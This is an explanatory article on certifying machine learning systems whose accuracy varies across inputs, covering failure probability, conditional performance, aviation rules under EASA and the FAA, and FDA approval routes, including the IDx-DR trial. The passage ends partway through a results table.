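# Certifying machine learning systems whose performance varies across inputs

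## What a certificate states, and why learned performance is uneven

A certificate is a formal statement by an authority or an accredited body that a product meets stated requirements. Buyers, passengers and patients rely on certificates for products they cannot examine themselves, such as aircraft, medical devices, toys and radio transmitters. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. It fits certification poorly because a certificate usually gives one verdict on a whole product, but a learned model may do very well on most inputs and badly on a minority of them. For example, a camera system may recognise pedestrians reliably in clear weather and often miss them in fog.

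### Who assesses, against what, and what follows from a pass

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment, the procedure behind a certificate, as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. A requirement is any stated need or expectation, typically found in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. The assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, reviews it, and makes a yes-or-no decision on whether it demonstrates fulfilment. If the decision is yes, the assessor issues a statement of conformity, which conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. The statement's scope is the range of products or characteristics it covers, and several of the approaches to certifying learned systems work by narrowing that scope.

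The maker, the buyer or an independent body may carry out the assessment. ISO/IEC reserve the word "declaration" for a maker's own statement and "certification" for an independent body's. When a regulator decides, the usual word is "approval". Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain that a declaration is generally enough where nonconformity would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Where more is at stake, an independent body does the assessment. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for instance, requires independent testing of children's products. Accreditation adds a check on the competence of the certifiers.

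In the European Union, a manufacturer must complete the conformity assessment before putting a product on the market. According to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance for manufacturers, some products allow self-assessment, while others need a notified body, which is an organisation designated by a member state to carry out assessments. The European Commission requires notified bodies to be independent, impartial and competent. A manufacturer who follows the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law, and a compliant product can circulate freely throughout the Union. The EU AI Act applies the same process to AI systems in high-risk uses.

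A certificate is only as good as the requirements behind it. Carnahan and Phelps point out that if a coffee pot standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element, it does not establish that the pot is safe. They also prefer performance requirements to design requirements. A performance standard for a water pipe specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, and lets the manufacturer choose the material. Passing such a test supports a broad conclusion, because a pipe that holds at the test pressure will generally hold at any lower pressure. By contrast, a learned model's correct answer on one image is only weak evidence that it will be correct on a slightly different image.

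### Why a trained model errs on some inputs

Engineers who build a learned model choose a family of mathematical functions, collect examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, and run an algorithm that searches the family for a function matching the examples. The resulting function maps inputs to outputs, such as camera images to the labels "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of the French aerospace, rail and car industries, distinguishes three errors that this process introduces. Approximation error arises when no function in the family matches the true relation between inputs and outputs. Estimation error arises because the training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs, so the function that fits them best may not fit the rest. Optimisation error arises when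 the search stops without finding the function in the family that best fits the examples.

Estimation error partly explains why mistakes cluster. If the training data contain few foggy images, training does little to make the model accurate in fog. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a facial emotion recognition system whose initial certification relied on basic accuracy figures, with an overall accuracy of about 54%. A closer look at the training data found problems that the accuracy figure did not reveal: the data were imbalanced by age and race, and there were no augmentation images (extra images that developers add to widen the data) of people wearing head coverings.

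With ordinary software, an engineer can look for such gaps by comparing the program with its specification, but learned models have no complete specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that the training data substitute for one, and that listing the correct output for every possible input is infeasible in all but trivial applications. Even a modest requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, or how many misses in a row are tolerable. Engineers therefore state requirements as limits on the model's behaviour that allow some wrong outputs.

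The errors that remain are repeatable. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a model that no longer learns in use is a fixed mapping, so an input that produces a wrong output once will produce the same wrong output every time. Delseny and colleagues, by contrast, call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic. The two descriptions are compatible if "stochastic" refers to training, which depends on the sample of examples, and "fixed" refers to the finished model.

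Some current systems, however, can give different outputs for the same input. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI-produced information in public services, two runs of the same unchanged setup disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 5.42% of questions changed label at least once over five runs. For such systems, "wrong on this input" has to become "wrong on this input in a certain share of runs", and with that change the reasoning below still applies.

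### Failure probability

A fixed model that contains no randomness can still have a probability of failure, because chance can determine which inputs it receives. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) models software in this way, as a deterministic mapping whose inputs can count as random. Safety standards have traditionally set no probability targets for software, on the ground that it fails systematically and not at random, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) recounts.

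Pai defines the failure probability of a learned model on this basis. Write P(x) for the probability that input x occurs in use, and e(x) for a marker that equals 1 if the model's output on x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

failure probability = Σ P(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Suppose that only three images could ever occur, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and that the model misreads only the third. Its failure probability is 0.02. If the third image becomes five times as common, the failure probability rises to 0.10, although nobody has touched the model.

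The 2022 paper on assurance cases accepts that learned components fail systematically and still argues for a target probability. Its reasons are that systematic faults also contribute to the overall failure rate, that a learned component very probably retains some of them, and that engineers have good techniques for estimating how often inputs will trigger them. This seems right, but the argument is weakest where it relies on P(x), the distribution of inputs. Burton notes that nobody can characterise this distribution perfectly for a task as complex as automated driving, so any stated failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. A failure probability therefore applies to a model under assumed conditions of use, and a certificate that quotes the number without those conditions is incomplete.

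### Average and conditional performance

A model's average performance is one minus its failure probability, which is the share of inputs it gets right when each input is weighted by how often it occurs. Conditional performance is the same share within one group of inputs, such as images taken in fog or patients with dark skin. It equals the total probability of the inputs in the group that the model gets right, divided by the probability of the whole group.

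The two can lie far apart. Take a pedestrian detector that is right on 98% of inputs overall, and suppose that fog makes up 5% of its use. Out of 10,000 inputs the figures could be these:

| Condition | Inputs | Wrong outputs | Right within the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 50 | about 99.5% |
| All inputs | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

Three quarters of the errors occur in fog, which makes up one twentieth of use. Accuracy in fog could be even lower than 70% with the same 98% average. If all 200 errors occurred in fog, the detector would be right there only 60% of the time. If a condition makes up 2% of use or less, the model could be wrong on every input in that condition and still average 98%.

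*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical railway system that must miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. The system misses people with light skin in one case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in two cases in 100 million. With equal numbers of both, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system would pass, even though people with dark skin face 200 times the risk of people with light skin and twice the permitted level. The paper concludes that the limit must hold regardless of skin colour. Two systems with nearly the same average may also fail on different inputs. In *Beyond accuracy*, the accuracy of different configurations ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received labels that differed between configurations.

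When performance differs across conditions, the average also depends on how often each condition occurs. If the pedestrian detector moves to a region where fog accounts for 10% of use, its average drops from 98% to about 96.5%, even though neither conditional figure changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those on which developers trained or tested it.

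### What a finite test can establish

Assessors cannot know P(x) exactly or try every input, so they estimate performance from a sample. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) explains that if testers draw inputs at random from a distribution that reflects the intended pattern of use, the results support probabilistic conclusions about reliability in use. A hand-picked set of difficult cases may be better at finding faults, but a model's pass rate on those cases does not estimate its average performance.

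A random sample still leaves uncertainty. If the detector gets 980 of 1,000 random test inputs right, its estimated accuracy is 98%, but a slightly better or worse model could easily have produced the same score. A confidence interval gives a range for the true accuracy, here about 96.9% to 98.8% at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if testers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, at least about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For safety, usually only the unfavourable side matters. A lower confidence bound is a single figure that the true accuracy exceeds with the stated confidence, here about 97.1%. This is equivalent to an upper bound of about 2.9% on the failure probability.

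Bounds are much weaker for small groups of inputs. About 50 of the 1,000 test inputs would show fog. If the detector gets 35 of those right, the estimate is 70% and the 95% lower bound is about 58%.

The number of tests also climbs quickly with the precision required. Pai works through a system that watches for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxies, and uses a formula that holds whatever the distribution of the data:

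n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here n is the number of independent samples, ε the tolerated gap between measured and true failure probability, and δ the accepted chance of a larger gap. With ε at 0.012 and δ at one in a thousand, n is 26,393. Halving the tolerated gap quadruples n. Purely random sampling would take more than half a million inputs to reach the same precision for a condition that makes up 5% of use. Pai calls the formula pessimistic and notes that other methods may need fewer samples. Independence is a real constraint, though, because successive frames from one camera resemble each other, so a thousand frames from a single taxi run amount to far fewer than a thousand tests.

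### Five approaches and the questions that divide them

Regulators and researchers handle uneven performance in different ways. Avionics regulators mainly assess how rigorously a system was developed, and require more rigour when a failure would have more severe consequences. Medical device regulators may compare the results of a clinical study with a numerical threshold set in advance, and approve the device for a stated use. A performance envelope ties approval to operating conditions that engineers record in an operational design domain, with a promised level of performance for each part of the domain. Under a partial scope, the system makes only the decisions it is approved to make, and a person or another system makes the rest. A statistical guarantee is a bound on the failure probability, based on random tests within a defined domain.

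Five questions divide these approaches:

- Does a good average protect particular groups and conditions?
- Can testing show that dangerous failures are rare enough?
- Can a system detect, during use, that it has left its approved conditions?
- Who should set the required level of performance?
- Does a certificate stay valid after deployment, when the inputs or the model may change?

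## Avionics: approval based on the rigour of development

Aviation regulators judge aircraft software mainly by how carefully engineers developed it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are now extending this practice to learned components, although it does not assign failure probabilities to software. Under this practice, a wrong output in rare conditions is an error that engineers must find and remove, even if it barely affects average performance.

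### A number for hardware, a level of rigour for software

Before engineers build an aircraft system, they list the ways it could fail and grade each one by the severity of its worst credible effect. The grade fixes a safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability of the failure. It also fixes a development assurance level, which determines how much rigour the developers must apply. For large aeroplanes the two correspond as follows:

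| Severity of the failure | Safety objective, per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a slight increase in crew workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A |

Engineers divide the safety objective among the parts of the system with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would make the whole system fail. Pai explains that only hardware parts receive a numerical share of the objective. Software parts receive only a development assurance level, because the committees that wrote the software guidelines deliberately left out failure probabilities.

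Aviation regulators treat software differently from hardware because the two fail differently. Hardware wears out or breaks, and engineers can measure how often a pump or sensor does so. Software fails systematically, because a mistake in the program is in every copy from the start. Regulators would rather have the developer find and correct the mistake than estimate how often it will cause a failure.

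This reasoning has an advantage for systems that perform unevenly. A requirement applies to every input it covers, so a program that mishandles a rare combination of speed and flap setting violates its requirements just as much as one that mishandles a common combination. The regulator also does not need to know the distribution of inputs, or to see tests that demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion.

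Pilots want regulators to hold learned systems to the same practice. In Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that calling a system "AI" doesn't justify accepting less control or understanding of it, and that a system is unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow how it makes decisions.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the first international standard for learned components in aviation, and the draft also keeps the yes-or-no verdict. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the FAA, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The committee leaves existing system-level standards unchanged and adds rules only for what is new about machine learning. The draft requires more objectives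 and more evidence where a failure would be more severe.

The same presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is compatible with a verdict of "correct" if the requirement itself allows some errors, because a model is then correct when it makes no more errors than the requirement permits. The verdict is still binary, but it protects people in fog only if the requirement limits errors in fog, rather than only errors overall.

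### DO-178C step by step

The rules for conventional software are in DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011. Both the FAA and EASA accept it as a way of showing that airborne software complies with the law. Developers who follow it write requirements, trace them to the code, test the code against them, and measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. Each step is difficult to apply to a neural network, a learned model whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of weights, which are numbers set by training. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes most of these difficulties from an industry perspective.

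**Requirements.** Developers first state what the software must do in sentences precise enough to check, for example, "The system shall sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up." They then refine these into low-level requirements from which a programmer can write code directly. With a neural network, developers can still write a top-level requirement, such as "detect no-entry signs", but they cannot refine it in this way, and the training data take the place of the low-level requirements.

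**Traceability.** Next, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. A reviewer can then find the requirement behind the line that compares altitude with 500. The links also expose missing functions and functions that no requirement covers. Reviewers can't trace a neural network's weights this way, because a single weight contributes a little to almost every output and has no meaning that a person could match to a requirement.

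**Tests.** Developers derive test cases from the requirements, including cases with abnormal inputs. For the landing gear warning, they can infer a good deal about behaviour at all other altitudes from tests at 499, 500 and 501 feet, because the code makes a single comparison. Images have no such boundary to test around. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aircraft, concludes that statistical testing alone is insufficient because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a very large input space.

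**Structural coverage.** Finally, developers measure which parts of the code the tests have run. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change its result independently. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. In a neural network, however, every input passes through essentially the same sequence of multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, so full coverage does not show that the network has been tested thoroughly.

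Developers train a neural network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on small, certified processors in the aircraft. The conversion can change the outputs slightly, so results from the training computer may not hold for the converted model. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem.

Mathematical proof can restore part of what is lost. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that Reluplex, the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Such a proof covers every input in a region, which no test campaign can do. But someone has to state the property mathematically first, which is feasible when the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and much harder when the network must recognise every sign a person would.

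### Learning assurance

EASA's response is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to data and training. Its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, calls for planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and generalise well enough to unseen inputs. "Errors" here means mistakes in the learning process, such as a data set without night images, whereas in DO-178C it means any mistake in the program. The finished model may still give some wrong outputs.

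The procedure comes from two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a system that guides landings by camera. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report on the second, which ran until May 2021 and studied a system that detects other aircraft by camera. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. The projects turned the V into a W by adding a second V for data and learning. The steps are:

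1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the system.
2. They collect, label and prepare separate data sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose performance metrics, candidate model designs and the computing environment for training.
4. They train candidate models and compare them on the validation data until they have a best one.
5. They evaluate that one model on the test data, to estimate its performance on unseen inputs and to learn how it fails.
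6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. They check that the converted model still performs as required, and that it runs within its limits of time and memory.
8. They verify independently that the data matched the requirements and that the developers used them correctly throughout.
9. They verify the whole system against its requirements, as in ordinary development.

Step 5 involves a single model because the best score among many would partly reflect luck. If engineers scored 50 models on the test data and kept the best, that model would probably do worse in service than it did on the test. Cima and colleagues therefore allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control.

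EASA turned the procedure into numbered objectives in a series of concept papers. It published Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person who oversees them. The guidance is an early indication of what EASA will expect and is not binding, but EASA can apply it to an individual project through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product. According to EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, the agency was already doing this with the earlier papers.

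Several of the objectives concern uneven performance. Applicants must define performance metrics and validate the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They must also set quality requirements for their data, including completeness and correct labels, and check that the data meet them. Objective LM-04 calls for a quantifiable generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform on unseen inputs than on the data its developers used. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* adds that the applicant must show stable and robust behaviour across the whole operational design domain (the recorded operating conditions), including its edge cases.

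The usual generalisation bound limits only the average error, so a model could satisfy it and still fail in rare conditions. The objectives on data and on verification across the domain are the ones that could catch such failures. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes how EASA envisages showing that the domain contains no safety gaps, for example by dividing the range of operating conditions into small boxes and examining the amount of data and the stability of the model in each. However, the number of boxes grows very fast as conditions are added. Ten conditions with five ranges each already give almost ten million boxes, most of which would contain no data. The paper calls the required evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle.

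EASA has also admitted that the methods are unfinished. It left parts of its compliance guidance open until the MLEAP research project had studied generalisation, data completeness and robustness. In the meantime, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will accept no learned components at levels A or B, and at lower levels only those trained offline on labelled examples. An applicant cannot obtain a lower level by arguing that the learned component is only a small part of a larger system.

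### EASA's first rule proposal and the new concept paper

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal for binding rules on AI. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and, according to EASA's consultation page, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

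Under the main demands EASA described to Halldale, an organisation would have to define the operational domain of each AI system and show that the system's training, validation and test data represent the conditions in that domain. It would have to keep the data sets independent of one another, control their quality and record their origin. It would also have to define measurable performance indicators and monitor the system in service for deviations. A safety-related system could not keep learning in operation, so developers would train any new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change. EASA also proposes an initial limit on how critical a function AI systems may perform.

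These demands largely turn the concept paper's objectives into law. As described, they concern representative data. Such data contain few examples of rare conditions, so they do not by themselves guarantee good performance in those conditions. Whether an applicant has to do more depends on the performance indicators it defines and on what EASA accepts in each project.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit knowledge base. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

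*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes two ideas that would change the traditional approach. The first is a substitute for traceability. Developers cannot trace a learned model's output to a requirement, so they show instead that it occurred within the operating conditions they declared. This is a much weaker link, because an output within those conditions can still be wrong, whereas a line of code traced to a requirement is there for a known reason. According to the post, EASA aims to bound and manage uncertainty because nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system.

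The second idea is to give credit for a net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. If an AI system were shown to make operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. But EASA (2026) also insists, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. The two positions are consistent only if "safety" means the total effect on operations, which can improve while one group of flights becomes less safe.

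### The FAA and the evidence about the finished model

The FAA started later and works project by project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap applies the existing rules to AI wherever they are adequate and begins with low-criticality functions. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which adapt in use, and limits the first approvals to learned ones. Where the rules do not fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on a method for that project and record it in an "issue paper".

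The two agencies agree on more than their procedures suggest. Both begin with models that no longer change and with functions of limited criticality, and both refuse to relax the assurance level because a component is learned. They differ over what evidence matters most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the emphasis in the draft international standard on development processes, when it wants an evaluation of the deployed model itself. At technical meetings with industry, the FAA listed the characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate:

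- how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data;
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- the expected error when the model is in use, with a statistical level of confidence;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The FAA's concern seems well founded. With conventional software, a careful process produces code that a reviewer can read, so evidence about the process and evidence about the product support each other. With a neural network, a faultless process can still produce a model that misses signs at dusk, and reviewers would discover this only by examining the model itself. But measuring the model's expected error requires a distribution of inputs and a failure probability, which aviation's software rules were designed to avoid.

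The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would give both agencies a common method, as DO-178C does for conventional software. Without one, Bezzecchi and colleagues warn, manufacturers may have to go through certification twice. The draft covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in use, and it applies only to level C and below. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

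The standard is late. When SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025, it had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page on the committee, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027. The delay matters in Europe because EASA wanted the standard in time for its own rules.

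Those rules are also incomplete. NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework, and a second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, is meant to connect it to the existing regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the deployment of AI in the areas named by the AI Act among its objectives. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet issued the second proposal or responded to comments on the first, for which the comment period closed in March.

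### What regulators have approved so far

The best-documented case is a minor function that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is at level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence would demonstrate compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper that records the agreement.

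Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, document an approved method of showing compliance, which comes before the approval of a product. They go a little too far when they regard the project as proof that existing processes can certify a learned function. The project also avoided the hardest part of DO-178C, since developers do not have to measure structural coverage at level D. And because the network replaced a known algorithm, Collins could presumably compute the right answer for any input, which nobody can do for a camera image.

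Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists its guidance, research and rule proposals but no approved airborne system. The public evidence therefore shows an agreed method at level D in the United States, a draft standard that would go up to level C, and nothing at levels A or B.

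### From a safety objective to a miss rate

An applicant who follows all of this still has to decide how good the model must be. Pai notes that EASA's guidance does not explain how to derive the required model performance from a safety objective, and works through an example of doing so. Unusually, Pai gives the learned component both a development assurance level and a share of the safety objective, as if it were hardware.

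The example is the camera system that detects no-entry signs during taxiing. It is part of an aircraft emergency braking system, and Pai considers only its warning to the crew. Pilots watch for these signs anyway, so losing the warning is a minor failure, with a safety objective of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. In an earlier fault tree, the budget for signs missed by the learned component was 4 in 10,000 per flight. The analysts assumed two signs per flight and halved this to at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

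The component has about 1.2 seconds to confirm a sign when the aircraft taxis at its top speed of 30 knots. The detector must recognise a sign from up to 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds that a pilot needs to react, and about 20 more while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. In those 1.2 seconds, the detector examines 12 images and marks each as a hit or a miss. The component confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 are hits, and overlooks it otherwise.

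Suppose that the detector misses the sign in any one image with probability p, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution that governs the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and

P(sign overlooked) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 7 to i = 12 and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting this equal to 2 in 10,000 gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. With p = 0.1 the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the permitted level. A detector that fails on one image in ten would thus overlook only one sign in 20,000.

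The true miss rate must not exceed 0.124, while the rate that engineers measure on test data must not exceed 0.1. This margin allows for measurement error and determines how many test images they need.

The allowed miss rate depends heavily on the rule for confirming a sign. If the component needed 7 hits, the detector could miss only about 8% of images, and if it needed 5, about 17%. But requiring fewer hits makes it easier for the component to confirm a sign that is not there. Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation and accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The allowed miss rate also depends on the statistical model. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different distribution and allowed a miss rate of 19% with 5 hits. By the binomial formula, the component would then overlook about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the objective.

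The weakest assumption is independence, as Pai acknowledges. The 12 images show the same sign, from nearly the same angle and in the same light, within about a second. If dirt or glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector would either recognise a given sign in all 12 images or miss it in all 12. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the component would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective.

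One of Pai's two replies is that random misses lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong, so a requirement derived from random misses is a tolerable minimum. This does not remove the problem, because a detector that misses 10% of images will overlook far more signs than the binomial formula predicts if its misses fall on the same few signs.

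The other, better reply is that Pai uses the binomial model only to set the requirements, and insists that engineers verify the component on realistic, correlated images. They must check both the limit of 2 in 10,000 for whole signs and the limit of 0.1 for single images. The whole-sign check is the one that protects the aircraft, and it requires image sequences of a great many different signs. But both limits are averages over all taxi operations, so a detector could meet them while missing signs in fog much more often than average.

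## Medical devices: approval against a clinical threshold for a stated use

Medical regulators accept some errors, because doctors have always worked with tests that are sometimes wrong, whereas aviation regulators want developers to find and remove errors before a system flies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a diagnostic device that will miss the disease in some patients, provided that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for a defined intended use. The intended use is the purpose, patients, users and setting for which the manufacturer seeks approval. The measured error rates then go on the label so doctors can take them into account.

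### The case for accepting a known error rate

Medicine usually measures a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test detects, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both are forms of conditional performance. A regulator who looked only at average performance could approve a useless test. If 24% of patients have an eye disease, a device that labels everyone healthy is right 76% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero. Separate figures also let the regulator weigh the two errors differently, since a false alarm may lead to one unnecessary appointment and a missed disease may lead to blindness.

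The main argument for tolerating errors is that patients without the device are not safe either. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They note that fewer than half of patients with diabetes get eye exams as often as doctors recommend. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly found on average 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

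Suppose half of 100 people with retinopathy see an ophthalmologist who detects 73% of cases. About 37 of the 100 get a diagnosis. If all 100 were tested at their GP's practice with a device that detects 87% of cases, 87 would be diagnosed. No real programme reaches everybody, but a regulator who rejected the device for missing 13% of cases could easily leave more people undiagnosed.

A narrow intended use makes such a judgement manageable. The FDA approved IDx-DR to detect retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of it, using one model of camera, and a trial could test that claim. The label warns that the device does not screen for other diseases. In the trial, the device did not flag 6 of the 11 participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, so a claim that it detects "eye disease" would have been false.

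The argument assumes, however, that the error rates on the label roughly hold for every group of patients.

### Three routes to the US market

Whether a manufacturer has to measure error rates in a clinical study depends partly on the route by which the device reaches the market. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, describe three:

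- Premarket approval is the most demanding route and typically applies to devices that pose a substantial risk of illness or injury.
- De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, because there is no earlier one to compare it with.
- A 510(k) clearance, which takes its name from a section of the law, is for devices that resemble one already on the market.

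Of the 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues studied, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval.

A manufacturer that uses 510(k) must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective as the predicate, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Because the standard is relative, a new device that detects 80% of cases can pass if its predicate also detects 80%, without anyone deciding again whether 80% is good enough. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the manufacturer also does not have to test the device prospectively on people.

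The predicate need not contain any AI. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA confirms that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a device without AI. Lin and colleagues report that a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance descend from such devices. The predicate can in principle be decades old. A 2021 clearance letter to Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx), reproduced by Innolitics, still contains the standard wording about devices on sale before 28 May 1976, when the Medical Device Amendments became law.

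Lin and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over generations of devices. If five successive devices are each two percentage points less sensitive than their predicates, and the FDA accepts each difference as too small to matter, the fifth will be ten percentage points less sensitive than the original. Comparison with a predicate is still a sensible shortcut when the predicate has good evidence behind it and the new device differs little. The first device in each chain therefore matters a great deal, which is why the IDx-DR trial is important.

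### How the IDx-DR trial worked

Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial from January to July 2017 at 10 primary care practices across the United States. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes, aged 22 to 84, who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. IDx-DR had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy, which meant level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or a swelling of the central retina called macular oedema. For each participant, the procedure was as follows:

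1. A member of the practice's staff, with four hours of training and no earlier experience of eye imaging, took two photographs of each eye.
2. The software checked the quality of the images. If it rejected them three times, the operator widened the participant's pupils with eye drops and made up to three more attempts.
3. If the images were good enough, the software reported either that it had detected more than mild retinopathy or that it had not. Otherwise it reported insufficient quality.
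4. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic photographs with a different camera, and a scan that shows the thickness of the retina.
5. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's result. Their grading counted as the truth.

IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the software and results until the trial ended. During the study, a statistician who could not see any results directed recruitment towards people with poorly controlled blood sugar, so that the trial would include enough cases of retinopathy. Such participants made up 319 of the 819 whose results the investigators could fully analyse.

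Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all procedures. The reading centre could not fully grade 40 of these, which left 852:

| Result from IDx-DR | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or no retinopathy | Total |
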